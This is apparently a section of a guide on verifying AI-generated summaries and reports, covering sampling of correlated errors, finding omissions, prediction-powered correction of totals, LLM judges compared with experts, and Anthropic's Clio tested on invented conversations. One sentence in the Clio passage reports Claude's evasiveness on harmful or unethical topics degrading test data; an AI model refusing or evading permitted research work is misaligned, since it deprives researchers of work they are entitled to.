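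### Errors that occur together

*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that testing many animals from a few farms gives less information than testing the same number from many farms, because animals on the same farm tend to share infections. Claims in the same report can also share errors, so an expert may learn more by spreading the same number of checks across more reports.

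Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent checks by dividing the total number of claims checked by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims checked per report and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same report are correlated, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.3, checking ten claims in each of 20 reports is equivalent to only about 54 independent checks, while checking two claims in each of 100 reports is equivalent to about 154. The reviewer reads 200 claims either way, but with 100 reports she may have to open five times as many sources, which takes longer.

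When errors might be confined to one product, language or office, the team should check some outputs from each. Suppose a company has 20 offices, and the tool mislabels every ticket from an office that supplies 1% of the total. An expert who catches 80% of errors and checks 60 random tickets has a 38% chance of finding the problem. If she instead checks three tickets from each office, still 60 in total, her chance is 99%.

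Periods of time also count as groups. Meletis and colleagues note that the less often vets test, the longer an infection can go unnoticed. A thorough check of the ticket report in January would have revealed nothing about the import in March. A few checks every week would be more useful than a single thorough one, with extra checks after any change to the model, the prompt or the systems that supply the data.

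### Starting from the source to find omissions

To measure omissions, a reviewer has to sample the source, decide what the summary should contain, and check whether it is there. If she samples claims from the summary instead, she will never draw one that the summary left out.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, includes a check of this kind. A language model first screened the titles and abstracts of papers for relevance. An engineer who couldn't see the model's decisions then screened 322 of the papers, chosen at random, and judged 53 relevant. The model had rejected two of those 53, or 3.8%, though with so few papers the true share of relevant papers it rejected could be as high as about 13%. An engineer who checked only the papers the model accepted would have missed both.

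Before opening the report, the support coordinator could similarly read 100 random tickets and write down what managers ought to know. Someone checking the summary of a long interview could do the same with a few random pages of the transcript. Doing this first also keeps the summary from influencing what the reviewer thinks is important.

Reading tickets at random won't reliably reveal rare problems. If 10 of the 10,000 tickets describe a dangerous fault, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one. For problems this serious, the coordinator would do better to search all the tickets for words such as "fire" or "injury" and check whether the report mentions what she finds.

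### One claim at a time

A reviewer should judge each claim separately, whichever outputs she picks, because people tend to approve a whole summary when most of it is right. Separate judgments also show the engineer which claims to fix.

If a reviewer has time to check only some of the claims, finding no errors is weaker evidence that the text is correct when the text is longer. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much weaker. Suppose half of all texts are correct and each of the others contains two false claims. A reviewer checks five random claims per text, judges them all correctly, and passes the text if all five are true. If a text has n claims, two of them false, the chance that she checks neither false claim is (n − 5)(n − 6) / [n(n − 1)].

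| Claims in the text | Faulty texts that pass | Chance that a text that passed is correct | Checks needed to raise that chance to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

With 80 claims, passing the check raises the chance that a text is correct from 50% to 53%. To keep that chance at 80%, the reviewer has to check half of the claims, however long the text is. Bańka and Chudziak therefore suggest either increasing the number of checks as texts get longer or limiting their length.

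The calculation assumes a reviewer who catches every false claim she reads. A reviewer who reads all 40 claims but catches only 20% of the false ones would miss both false claims 64% of the time. A text she passed would have a 61% chance of being correct, so her check of all 40 claims would be less informative than a perfect reviewer's check of 20. If she caught 80% of false claims, a text she passed would have a 96% chance of being correct.

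### Correcting a total with expert labels

Many reports use totals, such as the share of tickets that are billing complaints. An expert's sample can be used to correct these numbers as well as test them. Suppose the tool labels 3,000 of the 10,000 tickets, or 30%, as billing complaints. The coordinator labels a random 200 without seeing the tool's answers.

| | Coordinator: billing | Coordinator: other | Total |
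|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: billing | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Tool: other | 4 | 136 | 140 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The tool made 20 false alarms and missed 4 real billing complaints, so it overcounted by 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points. Subtracting 8 points from 30% gives a corrected share of 22%.

This method, called prediction-powered inference, comes from the 2023 paper of that name by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. The estimate is the tool's average over all the tickets, minus its average error in the expert's sample. To find the margin of error, we score each sampled ticket +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 if the labels agree. The variance of these scores is 24/200 − 0.08² = 0.1136, and the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.1136/200), or about 4.7 points. The full formula has another term for cases where the larger set is itself a sample, but it isn't needed here because these 10,000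 tickets are everything the report covers.

The coordinator's 200 labels alone would also give an estimate of 22%, because the tool happened to apply the label to the same share of her sample as of all the tickets. But the margin of error would be 5.7 points. She would have to read about 300 tickets to reduce it to 4.7 points without the tool's labels.

A very inaccurate tool can make the estimate less precise than one based on the expert's labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the tool's labels a weight, which falls towards zero when they are uninformative. Here the best weight is about 0.64, which reduces the margin to about 4.1 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses this weighted formula to combine automatic scores with a few human ratings when evaluating AI output.

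Teams can also choose the sample size in advance. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for this, and warns that people who treat a model's labels as correct will plan too few expert labels. For a margin of two points, the coordinator would need to label roughly 800 tickets with the weighted method, or about 1,650 if she ignored the tool.

The correction applies only to the total. About 1,000 tickets that aren't billing complaints would still carry the billing label, so the company shouldn't use those labels to decide which customers to offer a refund.

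### When the expert's sample isn't uniform

Design-based supervised learning, a closely related method, can give some records a higher chance of expert review than others, as long as each record's chance is known and greater than zero (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023, *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*). In its simplest form, the method keeps the tool's label for each record and, where the expert disagrees, adds the expert's label minus the tool's, divided by the record's chance of selection. The full method first trains a model to predict the expert's labels.

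In the ticket example, each ticket had a 1 in 50 chance of being selected, so each mistake the coordinator found represents 50. The corrected count is 3,000 − 20 × 50 + 4 × 50 = 2,200, or 22% again. She could instead have labelled 100 of the 3,000 tickets marked as billing and 100 of the other 7,000. With the same error rates, she would find about 33 false alarms, each representing 30 tickets, and 3 misses, each representing 70. The corrected count would be 2,220, and the margin would fall to about 3.6 points for the same amount of work.

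Egami and colleagues designed the method for questions about how one thing relates to another, such as which customers complain most about billing. In these analyses, even a fairly accurate tool can give misleading results. In one of their simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. This can happen because errors are rarely spread evenly. If a company sells a product called Invoice Manager and the tool labels every ticket that mentions it as a billing complaint, that product's customers will appear to complain about billing unusually often.

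### What the correction assumes

The expert's sample has to come from the same records as the total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes another correction, which uses the share of true cases a model recognises and the share of other cases it correctly rejects. In the coordinator's sample these were 40 of 44 and 136 of 156, and the formula again gives 22%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that measuring the two rates once and reusing them can produce large errors. If the true share stayed at 22% next month but the tool correctly rejected only 80% of other tickets instead of 87%, it would label about 36% as billing complaints. Correcting this with the old rates would give 29%, and subtracting the same 8 points as before would give 28%, both well above the true 22%.

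The engineer also must not tune the tool on the expert's sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used to correct them. If the engineer improves her prompt until it does well on the coordinator's 200 tickets, the tool will probably make fewer mistakes on those tickets than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

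The most important assumption is that the expert's labels are correct. Suppose an engineer who doesn't know the data reviews the same 200 tickets with the tool's labels in front of her, and notices only 4 of the 20 false alarms and 1 of the 4 misses. Her corrected share is 28.5%, with a margin of 2.2 points. Her result is further from the truth than the coordinator's but looks more precise, because the formula counts every error she overlooked as agreement. This is a good reason to have the reviewer label the tickets before she sees the tool's answers.

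*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to cases where ordinary reviewers label the sample and an expert rules on only part of it. The expert can concentrate on tickets where the reviewers disagree, but she must also check a random share of those where they agree, since they may have made the same mistake. In simulations, combining the reviewers' labels with the expert's rulings reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using her rulings alone, as long as the reviewers' labels were informative. The method treats the expert's rulings as the truth, so it can't correct any mistakes she makes.

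An expert's check also can't correct a badly chosen question. If the question on the form is whether a ticket is a cancellation request dated March, the coordinator will correctly answer yes for all 900 tickets, and the corrected total will be 900. The question has to be whether the customer asked to cancel in March, and whoever fills in the form has to know that the ticket's date might not be the date of the request.

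## What can be done when no expert can read the data?

Sometimes no expert can read the source of a summary because privacy rules forbid it, there is far too much text, or the people who knew the data have left. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the first two problems when it wanted to know what people used Claude for. Users were sending Claude millions of messages a day, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues report in *Clio* (2024) that about 10% of a sample of conversations contained private information.

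A team without an expert can have another model check the summaries, use an error detector built for its field, or test the tool on invented data whose contents the team knows. Each method can reveal errors that contradict the source, but none gives the team the knowledge it lacks about the data.

### How an LLM judge checks a summary

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an LLM judge with the formula ŷ = J(x, C), where ŷ is the verdict, x is the text to check and C is the supplied context, here the source. An ordinary judge can't look anything up, so it can check x only against C and what the model learned in training.

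Many checks split the work of checking a summary into small comparisons. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, measured faithfulness by comparing each summary sentence with the source and calculating the share without errors. They measured completeness by listing the source's key facts and calculating the share that a reader could infer from the summary. A summary with nine error-free sentences out of ten and 12 of the source's 20 key facts would score 90% for faithfulness and 60% for completeness.

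The completeness score depends on which items are on the list. To choose them, Min and colleagues studied human-written summaries from each field and found, for example, that meeting summaries usually cover decisions and proposals. An engineer could do the same with any weekly reports that the support team wrote before the company had an AI tool.

AI judges built on older models were unreliable at finding errors in real summaries. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied one-sentence AI summaries of hotel descriptions from the travel site trivago. Two sets of crowdworkers marked 320 and 315 passages as errors. GPT-4o marked 556, often for nonsensical reasons, and Gemma 3 marked 178. o3-mini was accurate but marked very few. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark more passages.

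Some much simpler tools agreed with people fairly well. On a separate set of 120 hotel summaries, the researchers compared automatic scores with the share of people who had seen an error. The correlation was 0.67 for a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and 0.63 for a count of how many of the summary's words appeared in the hotel's description. Such scores could help a team choose which summaries to check first, but a word count can hardly distinguish "has a pool" from "has no pool". The study doesn't show whether these tools are better than the LLM judges, which had the different task of marking the exact passages that were wrong. The crowdworkers' labels were also poor, since trivago's own experts found no error in 32 of 60 marked passages.

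A model acting as a judge can also approve a claim because it matches what the model learned in training. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) added short descriptions to news summaries. One addition described Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but was not in the article. Another version put Belfast in America. GPT-4o had to decide whether each summary had a true addition, a false one or none. Its F1 score, averaged over the three answers, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing.

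The researchers examined 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes. In 19 of them, it had found nothing wrong because it either relied on its own knowledge or treated the addition as if it came from the article. Making it search the article and a separate collection of facts for evidence corrected 9 or 11 of the 19, depending on the method.

A true statement about Belfast does little harm, but the same tendency is a bigger problem with data that follow unusual conventions. Suppose a company's financial year starts in February and a summary says its first quarter ends in March. A judge might accept this date because it is true of most companies. Qi and colleagues didn't test summaries that repeat an error in the source, because they assumed the news articles were correct.

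### Newer judges against domain experts

LLM judges now agree with experts quite often, though less often on summaries than on structured tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting facts, and 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports. Many of the studies it covers used older models.

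In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as judges of answers that physicians had already scored. The answers contained clinical reasoning rather than summaries. The table compares the best judge on each task with the agreement between physicians.

| Cases | Agreement between physicians | Best judge's agreement with physicians |
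|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Published case records | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

No model used as a judge matched the physicians on all five tasks. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed with them only 28 to 30% of the time. A team without expert labels could see that its judges disagree, but it couldn't tell which one to trust.

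A small amount of expert work improved the results. Buckley and colleagues further trained Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, on answers that physicians had scored. For the landmark cases, they used 93 answers about two cases, and agreement rose from 46% to 61%. The model can run on a single graphics processor inside a hospital, which helps when patient records can't leave the building. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead was less reliable, and on one task it reduced agreement from 76% to 67%. A judge trained this way may also copy the physicians' habits, and the researchers suspect that one generous verdict reflected a lenient grader.

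Using several AI models together as judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and models compared AI tools' answers to real clinical questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the others. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.07 for a panel of models.

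AI judges may also do worse on AI-written text, which is what a summary tool produces. *BenGER* (2026) tested judges on answers to German legal problems. Measured against one expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini was good enough to replace a human reviewer on human-written answers, but not on AI-written ones. An engineer who tested a judge only on old human-written reports could therefore overestimate how well it judges AI summaries. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an older judge, GPT-4o, gave AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam higher marks than the examiners did and missed most of the legal weaknesses they had named.

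### High agreement can hide missed errors

*A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (2026) describes a test of a tool that answers business questions from a database, a setting close to the ticket report. Three domain experts and an LLM judge scored 100 of the tool's answers, and their scores had a correlation of 0.89. But the scores covered five qualities, including relevance and language, so the correlation doesn't show that the judge noticed wrong numbers.

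In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge and the researchers agreed on whether an answer was faithful in 102 of 105 cases (97%). But the judge labelled every answer faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. A program that approved every answer without reading it would have agreed with the researchers just as often. Three errors are too few to measure how often the judge catches them, and the true rate could be as high as about 63%.

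Luo and Gao work at Meta on AI agents that answer customers for individual businesses. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), they recommend a measure that exposes this problem. Their "net detection rate" is the share of wrong outputs that a judge flags minus the share of correct outputs it flags. A perfect judge scores 1. The judge that approved all 105 answers scores 0, as does one that flags outputs at random. The same measure can be used to score human reviewers. In the earlier example, the person who caught 10% of wrong claims and rejected 2% of true ones would score 0.08, and the one who caught 70% would score 0.68.

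A judge also takes time to run. *DTScribe* (2026) describes a reporting tool built on models that run on an organisation's own computers. Adding a judge raised its accuracy by about 2% and its processing time from 318 to 905 seconds.

### The facts that nobody gives the judge

A judge that receives only the tickets has no more reason than the engineer to reject the count of 900 cancellation requests. A stronger model would probably approve the count too, because the tickets contain no mention of the import.

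Luo and Gao illustrate the same difficulty with a sentence that a shop's AI agent might write: "we ship to that address in three days". This can be true for one shop and false for another, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone. Luo and Gao's system therefore keeps each business's catalogue, policies and procedures in a single repository, and every judge works from the same version. It also records the agent's mistakes separately from cases where the business never supplied the necessary information. The whole system became more accurate over repeated audits, but they didn't test how much of the improvement was due to the repository.

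The support coordinator could help in a similar way without reading any tickets. She could write a page about the import, the meaning of the date field and the usual number of requests. A judge with that page in its prompt could then find a contradiction between the page and the report. The page would contain only what she remembered and thought worth mentioning, so someone should also ask her about anything unusual in the report.

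*Agent-as-a-Judge* also covers judges that gather their own evidence. A judge with access to the ticket system might find that 600 cancellation requests had arrived within a few minutes. It would still have to infer that they came from an import rather than a sudden wave of angry customers.

### A detector for medical summaries

Some companies sell error detectors for a particular field. In 2024 the healthcare AI company Mendel and the University of Massachusetts Amherst published a study of 100 medical summaries, half written by GPT-4o and half by Llama 3. According to Clinical Trials Arena, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one summary. At that rate, one clinician would need nearly four working weeks to label all 100.

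MedCity News' *How Often Do LLMs Hallucinate When Producing Medical Summaries?* reports 327 inconsistencies about medical events and 114 cases of incorrect reasoning in 50 summaries by GPT-4o. Llama 3's summaries were shorter and had 271 such inconsistencies and 53 cases of incorrect reasoning. Both models are old, so the counts are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers also tried Hypercube, a detector that combines medical knowledge bases with language processing and formal rules of reasoning (Xtalks, *Hypercube*). It overestimated the number of errors but found some that the experts had missed. The researchers proposed using it as a first step before expert review. Mendel, which announced the results in a press release (Mendel, 2024), sells Hypercube and so had an interest in a favourable result.

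Whether false alarms matter depends on who handles them. Suppose a summary tool makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong claims and 20% of the correct ones. It flags 45 wrong claims and 190 correct ones. An expert would have to read 235 claims instead of 1,000, which would save most of her time. An engineer without medical knowledge would have no good way to tell which 45 of the 235 are correct flags. If she deleted all the flagged claims, the report would lose a fifth of its correct content.

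A medical knowledge base should help with errors that conflict with general medical knowledge, such as a drug that doesn't treat the stated disease. It is less likely to help with errors that look medically normal, such as listing the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

### Testing on data with known contents

A team can test its system on invented data, which contain no secrets and for which the team knows the right answer. Anthropic used such data to test Clio, its system for finding out what people do with Claude.

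Clio first has a model write a short summary of each conversation that leaves out private details. Software then groups conversations whose summaries have similar meanings. Another model reads a sample of the summaries in each group, gives the group a title, and sorts the groups into broader categories. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a final check removes any that still contain private information. Analysts normally see only the remaining groups. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way costs about $49.

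To test Clio, the researchers chose 20 topics, such as financial planning. Claude divided each into narrower topics and wrote 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations without knowing the topics. The researchers then supplied the 20 topics, and Clio assigned each group to one of them. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English. In a second test, on 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of that drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the test conversations worse.

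Reviewers also compared Clio's summaries with 200 real conversations, which was possible because a small number of Anthropic's employees may read users' conversations for limited purposes. Half of the conversations were a random sample, and 93% of those 100 summaries were accurate (95% confidence interval 86% to 97%). The main fault was that summaries of long conversations about several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. Even when data is private, a few authorised people may be able to check a small sample.

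The 94% may not hold for real conversations, which don't come with a list of 20 correct topics. When Clio had to create its own broad categories, they were mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into one called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Claude also wrote the test conversations from topic descriptions, so they may well have been tidier than real ones, which can contain slang, sarcasm and changes of subject.

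High overall accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on rare topics. Suppose Clio recognises 94% of the conversations on every topic and assigns the rest evenly to the other 19 topics. The table shows what it would report for topics of different sizes.

| True share of conversations | Reported share | Conversations under the topic that don't belong there |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 6% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 25% |
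| 0.1% | 0.4% | 77% |

At the same accuracy, the report would give the correct frequency for a common topic but overstate a rare one fourfold. Real mistakes won't be spread so evenly, but a team that cares about something rare, such as reports of a dangerous fault, should test it separately. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns and can't prove that something is absent.

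Settings that work on test data may also fail on real data. Fox and colleagues chose cut-off scores for their LLM judges using clinical notes from which they had removed facts. None of the cut-offs carried over to notes from commercial tools, though one method still did better than the ordinary judges after recalibration.

Adding known records to a copy of the real data would bring the test closer to real conditions. The engineer could add 100 invented cancellation requests dated March and see whether the ticket report's count rises by 100. This would test the tool on real, untidy tickets, even though she doesn't know the true total. But if the count rose from 900 to 1,000, the tool would pass the test while still counting the imported tickets. An invented dataset has the same limit, because it would include a backlog with the wrong dates only if its designer had thought of that.

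### Which errors each substitute can find

The table combines the results above with the limits of each method. The entries on overgeneralisation are the least certain, because few of these studies measured it separately.

| Error | LLM judge | Field-specific detector | Test with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication or altered detail | Finds many, but may accept additions that are true or sound plausible | Finds many, with false alarms | Measures how often the tool makes them on test data |
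| Overgeneralisation | Finds some, but judges disagree about how broad is too broad | May find claims that conflict with the field's general knowledge | Measures it only if the test data include the conditions that a summary might drop |
| Omission | Misses most, even when working from a list of the source's facts | Needs a list of what the summary should contain | Measures it well, because the team knows what it put in |
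| Wrong scope or definition | Finds it only if someone supplies the missing facts about the data | Has the same limit | Reveals only the mistakes that the designer thought of |

A test with known answers can show that a tool tends to make a certain kind of error, but it can't flag a particular claim in a real report, as a judge or detector can. A team could therefore use the test to decide which errors the judge or detector should look for.

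A figure from outside the data may help more than another model in catching errors of scope. Checks on a data agent's queries wouldn't catch the count of 900, but comparing totals, as members of Congress did with the VA's contracts, might. If the billing department closed about 300 accounts in March, 900 cancellation requests need an explanation. The engineer can get the billing figure without reading a customer's ticket, and it gives her a specific question for the support team.
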